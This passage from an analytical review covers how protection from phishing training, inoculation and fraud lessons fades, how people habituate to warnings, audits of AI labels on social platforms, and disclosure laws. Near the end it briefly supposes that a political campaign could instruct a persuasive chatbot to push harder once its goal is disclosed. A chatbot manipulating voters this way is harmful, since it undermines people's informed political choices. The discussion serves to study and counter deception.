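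From six months on, scores were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial, so Reinheimer and colleagues recommend a reminder after half a year. Some knowledge may have remained, because the later groups had only 34 to 54 members each, too few to detect a small gain reliably. Another group, tested 12 months after the tutorial without any reminder, scored 1.55, higher than the groups at six and eight months. Scores declined after the first test, but the results cannot show exactly when the benefit ends.

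Other studies also disagree about how long protection lasts. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people's scores were back to their original level after four to five months, and a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the benefit of one session was gone after a month. Forgetting is probably not the only problem, because hospital staff who had completed their annual course in the past month did no better on simulated attacks than those who were overdue. Tests like the German one tell people to look for phishing, but employees at work have to think of it without being prompted.

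Reinheimer and colleagues also tested four reminders six months after the tutorial. Employees who had just watched a video scored 1.80, those who had worked through interactive examples scored 1.73, and those who had read a text scored 1.61. Those who had read a shorter text scored 1.56, the only score not significantly better than before the tutorial. None of the reminders brought scores back to 2.13.

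Six months later, the researchers retested 46 people who had seen one of the three longer reminders. The average scores were 1.96 for the interactive examples, 1.93 for the text and 1.77 for the video. The researchers recommend the video and the interactive examples because, they write, the text no longer had a significant effect by then. Their results contradict this, since the text group scored significantly higher than before the tutorial and slightly higher than the video group.

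It is also uncertain how much any of the reminders helped. The researchers compared the scores with those from before the tutorial, but a better comparison is with the 20 people who took both later tests without a reminder and scored 1.43. By a rough calculation, the three reminder groups' combined advantage over this group could be due to chance.

### Teaching manipulation techniques in advance

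Psychologists have developed a method called inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. People are first warned that someone may try to mislead them. They then see a weakened example of the deception and an explanation of what is wrong with it, so that they can recognise and refute the real thing. Some inoculations cover one false claim, while others cover a misleading technique that can appear in messages on any topic.

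Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested three formats. The first was a text about a misleading petition claiming that scientists disagree about human-caused climate change. The second was *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread humorous misinformation on a simulated social network and learn six common techniques. The third was a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days, such as a repeat of the text or a new version of the game.

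| Format | Effect straight after (d) | After 8 to 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The inoculation text had a large effect at first. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Without the inoculation, reading the petition lowered the average estimate by 4.8 points. Among participants who read the inoculation text before the petition, the average rose by 7.3 points. The text therefore seems to have both informed them about the scientific consensus and protected them against the petition.

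About half of the effect remained after eight days and 38 percent after 29 days. With a booster, 64 percent remained, but the difference from people without one was not statistically significant. The game's effect faded faster. Maertens and colleagues suggest that people remember a lesson about one claim more easily, and recognise the claim more easily when they see it again. A lesson about techniques covers more kinds of deception but requires people to spot a familiar trick in an unfamiliar message.

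The video's effect seems to have lasted best, with 78 percent of it left after 29 days. However, everyone in that experiment took a test right after watching, which can itself prolong the effect. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, found that people tested immediately after an inoculation video were still better than a control group at spotting untrustworthy posts 48 hours later (d = 0.42). Among people first tested after 48 hours, the effect was practically zero (d = 0.01). A second experiment with a game had very similar results.

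An earlier set of experiments on *Bad News* had similar results. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) reports that the game's effect remained stable for at least three months when researchers tested participants regularly, but was no longer significant after two months without regular tests. In a third experiment, researchers found no sign that participants had simply memorised their answers.

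More than five million American YouTube users have seen inoculation videos as advertisements, and Maertens and colleagues cite evidence that the effect on YouTube lasted at least 24 hours. But people who watch an advertisement do not normally take a test afterwards, so the 29-day result may be a poor guide to how long they stay protected.

### How far memory explains the decay

Researchers have traditionally thought that inoculation works by making people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend themselves. Maertens and colleagues argue that how long the effect lasts depends more on memory. In all three formats, people who remembered more of the lesson tended to resist misinformation better. This link alone does not prove that memory protects them, because attentive people may both remember more and judge posts more carefully.

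The boosters provide a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. In the video experiment, some participants later watched a second video that repeated how to recognise manipulative language. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 in this group, compared with 0.23 without a booster. In another group, which watched a video that stressed the threat of misinformation without repeating the lesson, the effect was 0.26.

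Other results fit the memory explanation less well. Showing the original video again improved memory at least as much as the special memory video did, but its protective effect was only 0.25. The booster version of the game also improved memory without a detectable gain in protection, though that experiment was small. The results also do not rule out a role for motivation, because the threat video did not make people more motivated to defend themselves, and a booster that did might have worked.

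### Lessons about investment fraud

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, studied a form of deception closer to the accounting department's case. In 2019 they randomly assigned 1,976 US adults to watch a three-minute video, read the same information as text, or receive no lesson. The lesson covered five tricks of investment fraudsters:

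- promising enormous returns
- posing as an expert
- claiming that many similar people have already invested
- creating urgency
- offering a gift so that the target feels obliged to give something back

Participants then read two fraudulent investment offers, based on real ones, and one genuine offer. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in each.

| Group | Fraudulent offers, straight after | Fraudulent offers, six months later |
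|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Both, three months apart | – | 5.2 |

At first, the lesson reduced willingness to invest in the fraudulent offers by about 40 percent. It had a much smaller effect on the genuine offer, so participants were not just rejecting every offer. Six months later, people who received one lesson were no more cautious about fraud than those who received none.

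Half of the people in the lesson groups received a reminder after three months, in the format they had not yet seen. At six months, they were 9.5 percent less willing to invest in the fraudulent offers than the group without a lesson, a reduction about a quarter as large as the original one. They were as willing as the others to invest in genuine offers, and more of them answered all five questions on a knowledge test correctly.

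The reminder may have worked because it was a second lesson or just because it was more recent. At the final survey, the reminder group's last lesson was three months old, while the other groups' was six months old. A single lesson might also have had some effect left after three months. Burke and colleagues did not test this, but could have by giving another group its first lesson at the three-month point.

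The reminder helped mainly people with higher scores for financial literacy and cognitive ability. In the lowest-scoring third on either measure, it had little or no detectable effect. Six months later, people in the lowest third for cognitive ability who had only read the text considered the fraudulent offers less risky than similar people without a lesson did. This result comes from one subgroup and may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check whether a campaign helps the people who find fraud hardest to recognise. Even with a reminder, participants were more willing to invest in the fraudulent offers than in the genuine ones.

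Warnings about a particular scam may fade faster than broader ones. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an earlier experiment in which a warning about the scam people then faced led more of them to refuse outright than a warning about a different scam. But the warning about the same scam seemed to lose its effect over time, while the other did not. Maertens and colleagues would expect the opposite, because they propose that lessons about one claim are easier to remember.

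### Warnings that people see again and again

Habituation can begin almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and continued to fall after that. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, held people's attention better.

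Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, extended this research to a working week. On five consecutive days, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and saw 40 different warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others varied, for example by gaining a red background or jiggling as they appeared. Brain activity and eye movements both showed that attention declined over the week, despite partly recovering overnight. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly.

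A second experiment tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and reviewed three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started.

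At first, students in both groups rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, the group whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, and the group whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76 percent. Changing the warnings' appearance therefore prevented about two thirds of the decline, but students who saw the changing warnings still accepted nearly twice as many dangerous apps as at the start.

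The statistical model of Vance and colleagues gives a rough idea of how quickly this happened. In the group with unchanging warnings, each further warning lowered the odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 2.7 percent. The average student saw about 71 warnings, so the odds fell to about a seventh (0.973⁷¹ ≈ 0.14), from about 8 to 1 to just over 1 to 1. The employee who receives 40 external emails a day sees that many banners in less than two days. The email banner might lose its effect faster or slower than the app warnings, because it does not ask for a decision and appears many times a day.

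The difference between the groups supports the idea that people stop paying attention to a familiar design. Students may also have become bored with the task or learned that ignoring a warning had no bad consequences, but this does not explain the difference, because both groups did the same task and faced the same consequences. Three weeks is too short to tell whether students would get used to the changes as well.

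AI labels seem especially prone to habituation, since people see the same badge repeatedly, mostly on harmless items. The label experiments by Gallegos, Altay, Höltervennhoff and their colleagues each lasted a single session, so they cannot show how people respond after months of seeing labels. Varying the design might slow habituation, but it would also make an official badge harder to recognise. How long the effects of intent disclosures last is also untested, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied only one conversation per person.

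A platform could measure habituation to AI labels by randomly assigning users to see labels on all AI-made posts, only on those likely to mislead, or on none, and testing their reactions after a day, a month and a year. If people habituate, users who see labels on all AI-made posts should respond to them less over time, while those who see them rarely should respond much as they did at first.

### Does persuasion fade faster than protection?

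Some of AI's influence lasts for weeks or longer, so fading protection matters more than it would if both faded equally quickly. As evidence, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed participants again after a month. The table compares these results with the protective effects, giving each later effect as a share of the initial one.

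| What the researchers measured | Interval | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change after talking to an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Opinion change after talking to an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 15% |
| Inoculation text (Maertens and colleagues) | 29 days | 38% |
| Inoculation video, with an immediate test (Maertens and colleagues) | 29 days | 78% |
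| Inoculation video, without an immediate test (Capewell and colleagues) | 48 hours | None detected |
| Phishing tutorial (Reinheimer and colleagues) | 4 months | 48% |
| Phishing tutorial (Reinheimer and colleagues) | 8 months | 27% |
| One lesson on investment fraud (Burke and colleagues) | 6 months | None detected |

These figures come from different tasks and groups of people, so small differences between them mean little. After about a month, an inoculation text and an AI conversation retained similar shares of their effects, so the figures are not evidence that protection generally lasts longer than persuasion.

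Timing also puts lessons at a disadvantage, because their protection begins to fade before the deception arrives, while the deception is strongest just after people encounter it. If a voter takes a course in spring and talks to a persuasive chatbot a week before an autumn election, the course's protection may be mostly gone by then, and most of the chatbot's influence will remain on election day.

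A disclosure at the start of the conversation avoids this problem because it only has to work while the chatbot is arguing. If it halves the initial change in opinion and the rest fades at the usual rate, the voter's opinion would have shifted half as much as without the disclosure, both on election day and a month later. That rate of fading is a plausible assumption, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not survey their participants again to test it.

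How long the persuasion lasts hardly matters in payment fraud, because an employee who believes a cloned voice for ten minutes can send the money in that time.

### How often to repeat a course

An employer can use a simple model to estimate what more frequent training would achieve. Suppose that protection halves every two months and that each session restores it completely. The share left after t months is then 2^(−t/2), which is 50 percent after two months, 25 percent after four and less than 2 percent after a year. If T is the number of months between sessions, the average over that time is:

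average share of protection = (1 − 2^(−T/2)) / (0.693 × T/2)

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which comes from averaging a curve that halves at regular intervals.

| Time between sessions | Average share of the initial protection | Share left just before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24% | 2% |
| 3 months | 62% | 35% |
| 1 month | 85% | 71% |

Quarterly training takes four times as much time per year as yearly training and gives about 2.6 times as much protection. The actual benefit of either depends on the course's initial effect, which may be small. If a course prevents 10 percent of failures at first, repeating it yearly would prevent about 2.4 percent on average, and repeating it quarterly about 6.2 percent.

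The half-life of two months is an assumption, and real effects may not halve at regular intervals. The inoculation text lost about half of its effect in eight days. At that rate, only about 9 percent would have been left after 29 days, but the researchers measured 38 percent. These estimates are imprecise, but the persuasive effect of AI also seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If training fades the same way, a yearly course could lose much of its effect within weeks but still give some protection at the end of the year.

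A new session may also fail to restore the full effect. At the German surveying office, the three longer reminders restored between half and two thirds of employees' original gain, though they took minutes and the tutorial had taken hours. Maertens and colleagues expect people to forget more slowly after enough boosters, but their experiments included only one booster.

The model also assumes that the threat stays the same and that people pay attention to every lesson. Employees may remember a lesson well but be unprepared when fraudsters switch to a trick it didn't cover. They may also stop reading lessons that come too often or seem too familiar. More frequent lessons are unlikely to help much if people close them within seconds, as often happened at the hospital Ho and colleagues studied.

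## Audits of AI labels on social media platforms

In the experiments on AI labels, researchers put the labels on the screen themselves. On a real platform, whether people see a label depends on the AI tool, the creator and the platform. Audits measure how often AI content is labeled, which gives a rough idea of coverage, the share of deceptive items that carry a notice.

### How a label reaches a viewer

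Suppose someone makes a video of an explosion with an AI tool and posts it on a social network. The labeling process has four steps, and each can fail.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The AI tool adds a provenance signal to the file | The tool adds none |
| Upload | The signal arrives with the file | Someone has removed it, or another platform has stripped it from an earlier copy |
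| Identification | The platform reads the signal, runs a detector or relies on the creator | The platform overlooks the signal, the detector misses the fake, or the creator says nothing |
| Display | The viewer sees a label | The label appears only in the description or a menu |

AI tools can add two kinds of invisible signal to a picture. One is metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the picture. Many companies follow C2PA, an industry standard for metadata that records where a file came from. The other is a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive when software discards the metadata.

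To recognise AI content from its metadata, a platform has to be able to read the format that the AI tool used. After a test in March 2026, the press standards body IPTC concluded that Instagram seemed to check IPTC's own metadata format but not C2PA, while LinkedIn seemed to check C2PA but not IPTC's format. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta's AI tool. Pinterest checked both formats but could not read the more complex version of C2PA that Google used.

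A detector is software that analyzes the picture itself and needs no signal. YouTube introduced one in May 2026. Because detectors can mistake human work for AI, YouTube lets creators remove the labels its detector adds. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined other platforms' policies and found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let creators appeal against a mistaken label.

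Without a signal or a detector, a platform depends on creators to declare AI content. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to declare realistic AI videos, but Instagram has no such rule for images, and X requires no declaration.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, criticised this dependence after a case from the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran. A Facebook user had posted a video of damaged buildings with the text "Live now - Haifa". Meta left the video up, although it appeared to be one that fact-checkers had identified as AI-made, according to the company's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* explains that a video got even the standard label only if its creator declared the use of AI or someone referred the case to Meta's policy team.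 NDTV reports that the board reversed Meta's decision and wanted a "High Risk AI" label on the video.

### What happened to 59 test uploads

Researchers can test whether a platform labels AI content by uploading files they know to be AI-made. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. In September 2026 they posted the files on four platforms with the standard settings, though only the eight videos went on YouTube, and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

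The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had run a similar test in March with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
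| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram seems to have improved greatly, though the two tests used different files and the September numbers are small. On YouTube, one more or one fewer label would have changed the rate by 12.5 percentage points. Six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description.

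Few of the failures were due to missing signals. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signals, but the platforms labelled only 34 of the 52 uploads of these files, by a count from the published results. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata but missed files from OpenAI and Runway that contained it. X labelled files from four tools, including its own Grok, but none from Adobe, whose files also followed the C2PA standard. Instagram and YouTube each labelled a file from Luma that had only a visible watermark, so they may have used a detector.

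Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, but those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools look for remained. TikTok consistently added new metadata to record its own AI label, but the other platforms mostly did not. In an earlier Washington Post test, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reporters posted a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora on eight platforms. No platform kept the C2PA metadata, and only YouTube gave any indication that the clip was AI-made.

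The loss of these signals matters when a video moves from one platform to another. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip of an apparent nuclear explosion whose creator had disclosed on YouTube that it was AI-made. The clip later appeared on TikTok without a label, presented as real footage from Iran. If the copy had still contained a signal, TikTok could have labelled it without the uploader's help.

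### Labels on deepfakes about risky topics

To find out how often labels appear on the posts people encounter, which test uploads cannot show, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They used 15 search words for topics where deception could do public harm, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform.

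The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from searches on risky topics. Only 14 of these 43, or 33 percent, carried one of the platform's AI labels. The count includes labels added by creators, so the share that platforms labelled on their own initiative may be lower. Because the sample is small, the results are compatible, by a rough calculation, with a true rate between 20 and 47 percent.

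The 59 deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The average was 8 million because a few had far more views than the rest. These figures cover both labelled and unlabelled deepfakes, including some from the searches about AI, so they do not measure how many people saw the unlabelled ones on risky topics.

Creators rarely made up for a missing label in other ways. Only one of the 43 deepfakes had a caption that mentioned AI. Across the whole sample, 31 of 141 AI-made or computer-rendered posts had a visible mark in the picture, but 14 of these marks were just a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers would not understand.

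Even when a platform applies a label, viewers may not see it. All labels on TikTok and X were visible without opening the description, compared with 82 percent on YouTube and 60 percent on Instagram. If a third of deepfakes carry a label and 60 percent of those labels are visible, about a fifth of deepfakes have a visible label (0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.2). This assumes that labels on deepfakes are as visible as other labels.

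Platforms can delete fakes or show them to fewer people instead of labelling them, so a low labelling rate does not mean that they ignore unlabelled fakes. In an EU database of moderation decisions, Instagram reported removing or demoting nearly all the content it had tagged as synthetic media. An audit of posts that are still online misses anything a platform has already deleted.

### How researchers decide what is fake

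The researchers first counted only posts with clear signs that a picture or video was AI-made or heavily altered, such as impossible shadows, garbled text or the watermark of an AI tool. They then asked whether the post showed something that could exist, looked like a genuine recording and could pass as authentic to someone with little digital experience who watches a video once at normal speed. This follows European Commission guidelines on deepfakes, but the category is broad because a realistic clip can qualify even if its creator did not mean to deceive.

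All three researchers judged the first 50 posts, and two judged each of the others. On whether a post was a deepfake, the pairs agreed in 84.3 percent of cases before they discussed their differences. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 50.6 percent, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.843 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.68. This is reasonably good on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the researchers still had to settle roughly one judgement in six by discussion.

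Agreement also doesn't reveal fakes that fooled everyone. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no clear signs of AI in five posts that carried a platform's AI label, so they regard their count of AI-made posts as a minimum.

The effect on the labelling rate is harder to predict. If the researchers missed another 20 deepfakes on risky topics and two of those had labels, the true rate would be 16 of 63, or 25 percent. If 12 had labels, it would be 26 of 63, or 41 percent. The lower figure seems more plausible if skilled deceivers hide visible flaws and also remove signals. The researchers also used watermarks and captions as clues, which made openly AI-made posts easier to identify. But they failed to recognise five labelled posts, so some convincing fakes do get labels.

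### Why earlier audits give different rates

Each audit counted something different, so the apparent decline in labelling since 2025 may not be real. That year, the research organisation AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok.

| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content in TikTok search results | 42% and 59% in two rounds |
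| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content in Instagram search results | 3 of 13 posts |
| Stanusch and colleagues, August–September 2025 | Posts by TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content | 43% |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Its own AI uploads to five platforms | 169 of 516 posts (33%) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes on risky topics on four platforms | 14 of 43 posts (33%) |
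| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Their own AI uploads to four platforms | 36 of 59 posts (61%) |

AI Forensics counted all AI images and videos, including cartoons and obvious jokes, while the 33 percent figure from 2026 covers only realistic deepfakes on risky topics. AI Forensics also accepted a hashtag such as "#ai" as a label, which Rijsbosch and colleagues did not. Test uploads measure only automatic labelling, because the researchers do not declare that their content is AI-generated, so the results cannot be compared with those of audits that include creators' own labels.

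Comparisons between similar audits suggest that labelling has improved. In an October 2025 test, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. By March, every platform it tested except Instagram had improved, and Instagram did much better in September.

Platforms also add more of the labels themselves than they used to. In June 2025, creators had added all but one of the labels that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok. A little over a year later, creators had added only 37 percent of the labels on TikTok and 42 percent of those on Instagram.

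### Why deceivers avoid labels

Someone who posts a fake war video as real footage has good reason to leave off the AI label, since even a plain label lowered belief in misleading images in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. The poster can also choose a tool that adds no signal identifying the video as AI-generated, or remove the signal before uploading. An unlabelled fake may even seem more credible if viewers expect platforms to label AI content.

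The best evidence that labels are rarer on deceptive content comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Fact-checkers examined widely seen posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Only 16.5 percent of the false or misleading posts with AI-made images or video had a visible label. One unlabeled YouTube video, with 61,700 views, showed an AI-made "Dr. Isabela Navarro" recommending honey to raise testosterone.

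This rate is much lower than the 43 percent that AI Forensics found among mass-produced TikTok posts at about the same time. The choice of platforms may explain part of the gap, since TikTok's labels are more prominent than most. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found far more labels on posts from searches about AI than on posts from searches about risky topics. This may be because people who are open about using AI also label their posts and leave the signals intact, but none of these audits could observe creators' intentions or whether they had removed a signal.

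Better technology may help less with deceptive posts, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose 95 of every 100 AI-made posts come from honest creators and five from deceivers. Signals survive in 90 percent of the honest posts and 10 percent of the deceptive ones. The platform labels 65 percent of posts with a signal. Half of the honest creators whose posts it misses add a label themselves, and no deceiver does.

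| | Honest posts labelled | Deceptive posts labelled | All AI posts labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform reads 65% of signals | 79% | 6.5% | 76% |
| Platform reads every signal | 95% | 10% | 91% |

With perfect reading, the platform could report labeling 91 percent of AI content, yet nine in ten deceptive posts would still have no label. A detector could catch more of these posts because it does not need the deceiver's cooperation. But existing detectors are easy to fool, according to Indicator. In August 2026, it found detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one.

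### What labels can do about careless creators

Labels added by platforms can still be useful if many creators are careless or indifferent and would accept them. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content. Only 10 percent of the creators labelled their posts consistently, and about 30 percent never did. The other 60 percent labelled only some posts, which looks more like carelessness than a plan to deceive. When accounts disclosed AI use in a description, 85 percent of the disclosures came near the beginning, where viewers could see them without opening the full text.

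TikTok itself had labelled only 1.38 percent of the posts, so it could have added many more labels without having to catch people who were trying to evade detection. More labels could prevent some deception even when the creator meant no harm, as with the explosion clip. A determined person could remove a signal in the file, but many people who repost a video probably just download it and upload it again.

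Lawful businesses do not always label their AI content either. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis by the company Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. The company flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI-made media, and 70 percent of that media looked realistic. Only two of the flagged files disclosed the use of AI. The count depends on how accurately the company detected AI content, and some of the ads may have used AI in ways that misled nobody. But regulators can find and fine a known brand far more easily than an anonymous account that posts fake war footage.

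## Disclosure laws and who carries the burden

Several governments now require labels and notices that companies used to add by choice. Their laws divide responsibility differently among the companies that build AI, the people who use it and the platforms that spread the results. The laws give the public no legal duty, but a notice helps only people who see it, understand it and act on it, so part of the burden still falls on the public.

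### What European Union law requires

The main EU rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets different duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design chatbots so that people know from the start they are dealing with an AI, and must mark AI-made output in a form software can read. Deployers must put a visible label on deepfakes, and on AI-written text about matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Viewers must be able to recognise the label without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark is not enough.

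Providers whose systems were already on the market had four extra months to add the machine-readable marks. That grace period ended on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Providers that fail to comply can now be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The platform audits predate the deadline, so they cannot measure the duty's effect.

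Providers do not have to identify a chatbot as an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly. Its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should also disclose whom they are acting for. This is a partial form of intent disclosure, because a buyer who learns that an agent works for the seller can guess its goal, but the agent does not have to reveal its instructions.

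The labelling duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The guidelines give the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. An earlier draft would have required a label if such content could influence political opinion, according to heise online's *AI Transparency*. A hobbyist who posts a fake war video may therefore not have to label it, while an influencer who regularly earns money from similar videos must. In both cases, the provider of the AI tool must still mark the file. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the exemption could apply to a large share of social media users.

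A gang that impersonates chief executives for a living would probably count as a professional deployer and have to label its video calls, but it is unlikely to comply.

Platforms that only spread other people's content are not deployers under the AI Act. Their duties come from the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, such as those to elections and public health. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that platforms are not directly obliged to use these labels, although Commission guidance on elections recommends using them and keeping them when users reshare a post. A platform can choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

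The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires more informative notices. Each notice must state that the ad is political, name the sponsor and, if the advertiser used personal data to choose the audience, explain the main criteria. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see it as a model for intent disclosure, which halved persuasion in their experiment.

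### Rules in China, California and New York

China's labelling rules give platforms a more direct role. A platform must check a file's metadata for an AI mark and, if it finds one, label the post as AI-made. If it finds none but the uploader declares the use of AI, it labels the post as possibly AI-made. If it has only detected signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI content. Platforms can therefore act on weak evidence without claiming certainty, though viewers may not notice the difference between these labels.

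California and New York regulate companion chatbots. In California, operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires reminders for users of all ages. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. This requirement depends less on lonely or distressed users heeding a general notice.

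| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, chatbots | Providers | Identity disclosure, unless obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, AI-made output | Providers | Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; for existing systems, 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, deepfakes | Deployers, except in personal use | Visible label | 2 August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Reduce systemic risks, with labels as one option | August 2023 for the first platforms |
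| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | Identify the ad, its sponsor and its targeting | October 2025 |
| China's labelling rules | AI services, platforms and uploaders | Visible labels and metadata | September 2025 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Operators | Identity disclosure, with reminders for minors | January 2026 |
| New York's companion chatbot law | Operators | Identity disclosure and regular reminders | November 2025 |

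None of the chatbot rules requires a company to reveal what a chatbot is trying to persuade people of.

### The record of mandated disclosure

Lawmakers have required disclosures from lenders, doctors, food companies and many others for decades. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such rules mostly fail because they depend on a long series of steps, and a failure at any one can make the disclosure useless. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision.

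Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that disclosures compete for attention. A single form may contain too much information, and even short notices can become too much if people see dozens a day. In their view, lawmakers keep choosing disclosure partly because it costs the government little and provokes less opposition than stricter rules.

AI labels are only a few words or a symbol, so they avoid the problem of long forms, but people still tend to stop noticing them after repeated exposure. Adding information about whether the content is true would make the labels more useful but harder to take in at a glance.

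Disclosure can make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, and their estimates were less accurate than without the disclosure. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

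A campaign could respond to intent disclosure in the same way. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could not adapt to the notice, but a real campaign could instruct its chatbot to push harder. However, the advisers only had to name a higher number, while the campaign would have to roughly double its chatbot's persuasive effect. The experiment already used the most effective instructions from earlier research.

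Disclosure can also improve behaviour if it makes companies or advisers avoid what they would have to disclose. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose the conflict, more of them turned it down, and their advice improved. But Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU altogether, blaming its new political advertising rules, so honest campaigns lost this way of reaching voters too.

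Intent disclosure is more likely than identity disclosure to have such an effect, because in the same experiment only intent disclosure increased support for penalties against the campaign. A campaign that must publish its instructions therefore has a reason to remove an order to conceal its goal, even if many voters never read the disclosure.

### Do warnings shift responsibility?

Critics often say that warnings make people responsible for dangers that companies could reduce at the source. A banner costs a company much less than redesigning a product or paying for losses. If a customer dismisses the banner and is harmed, the company can cite it to blame the customer.

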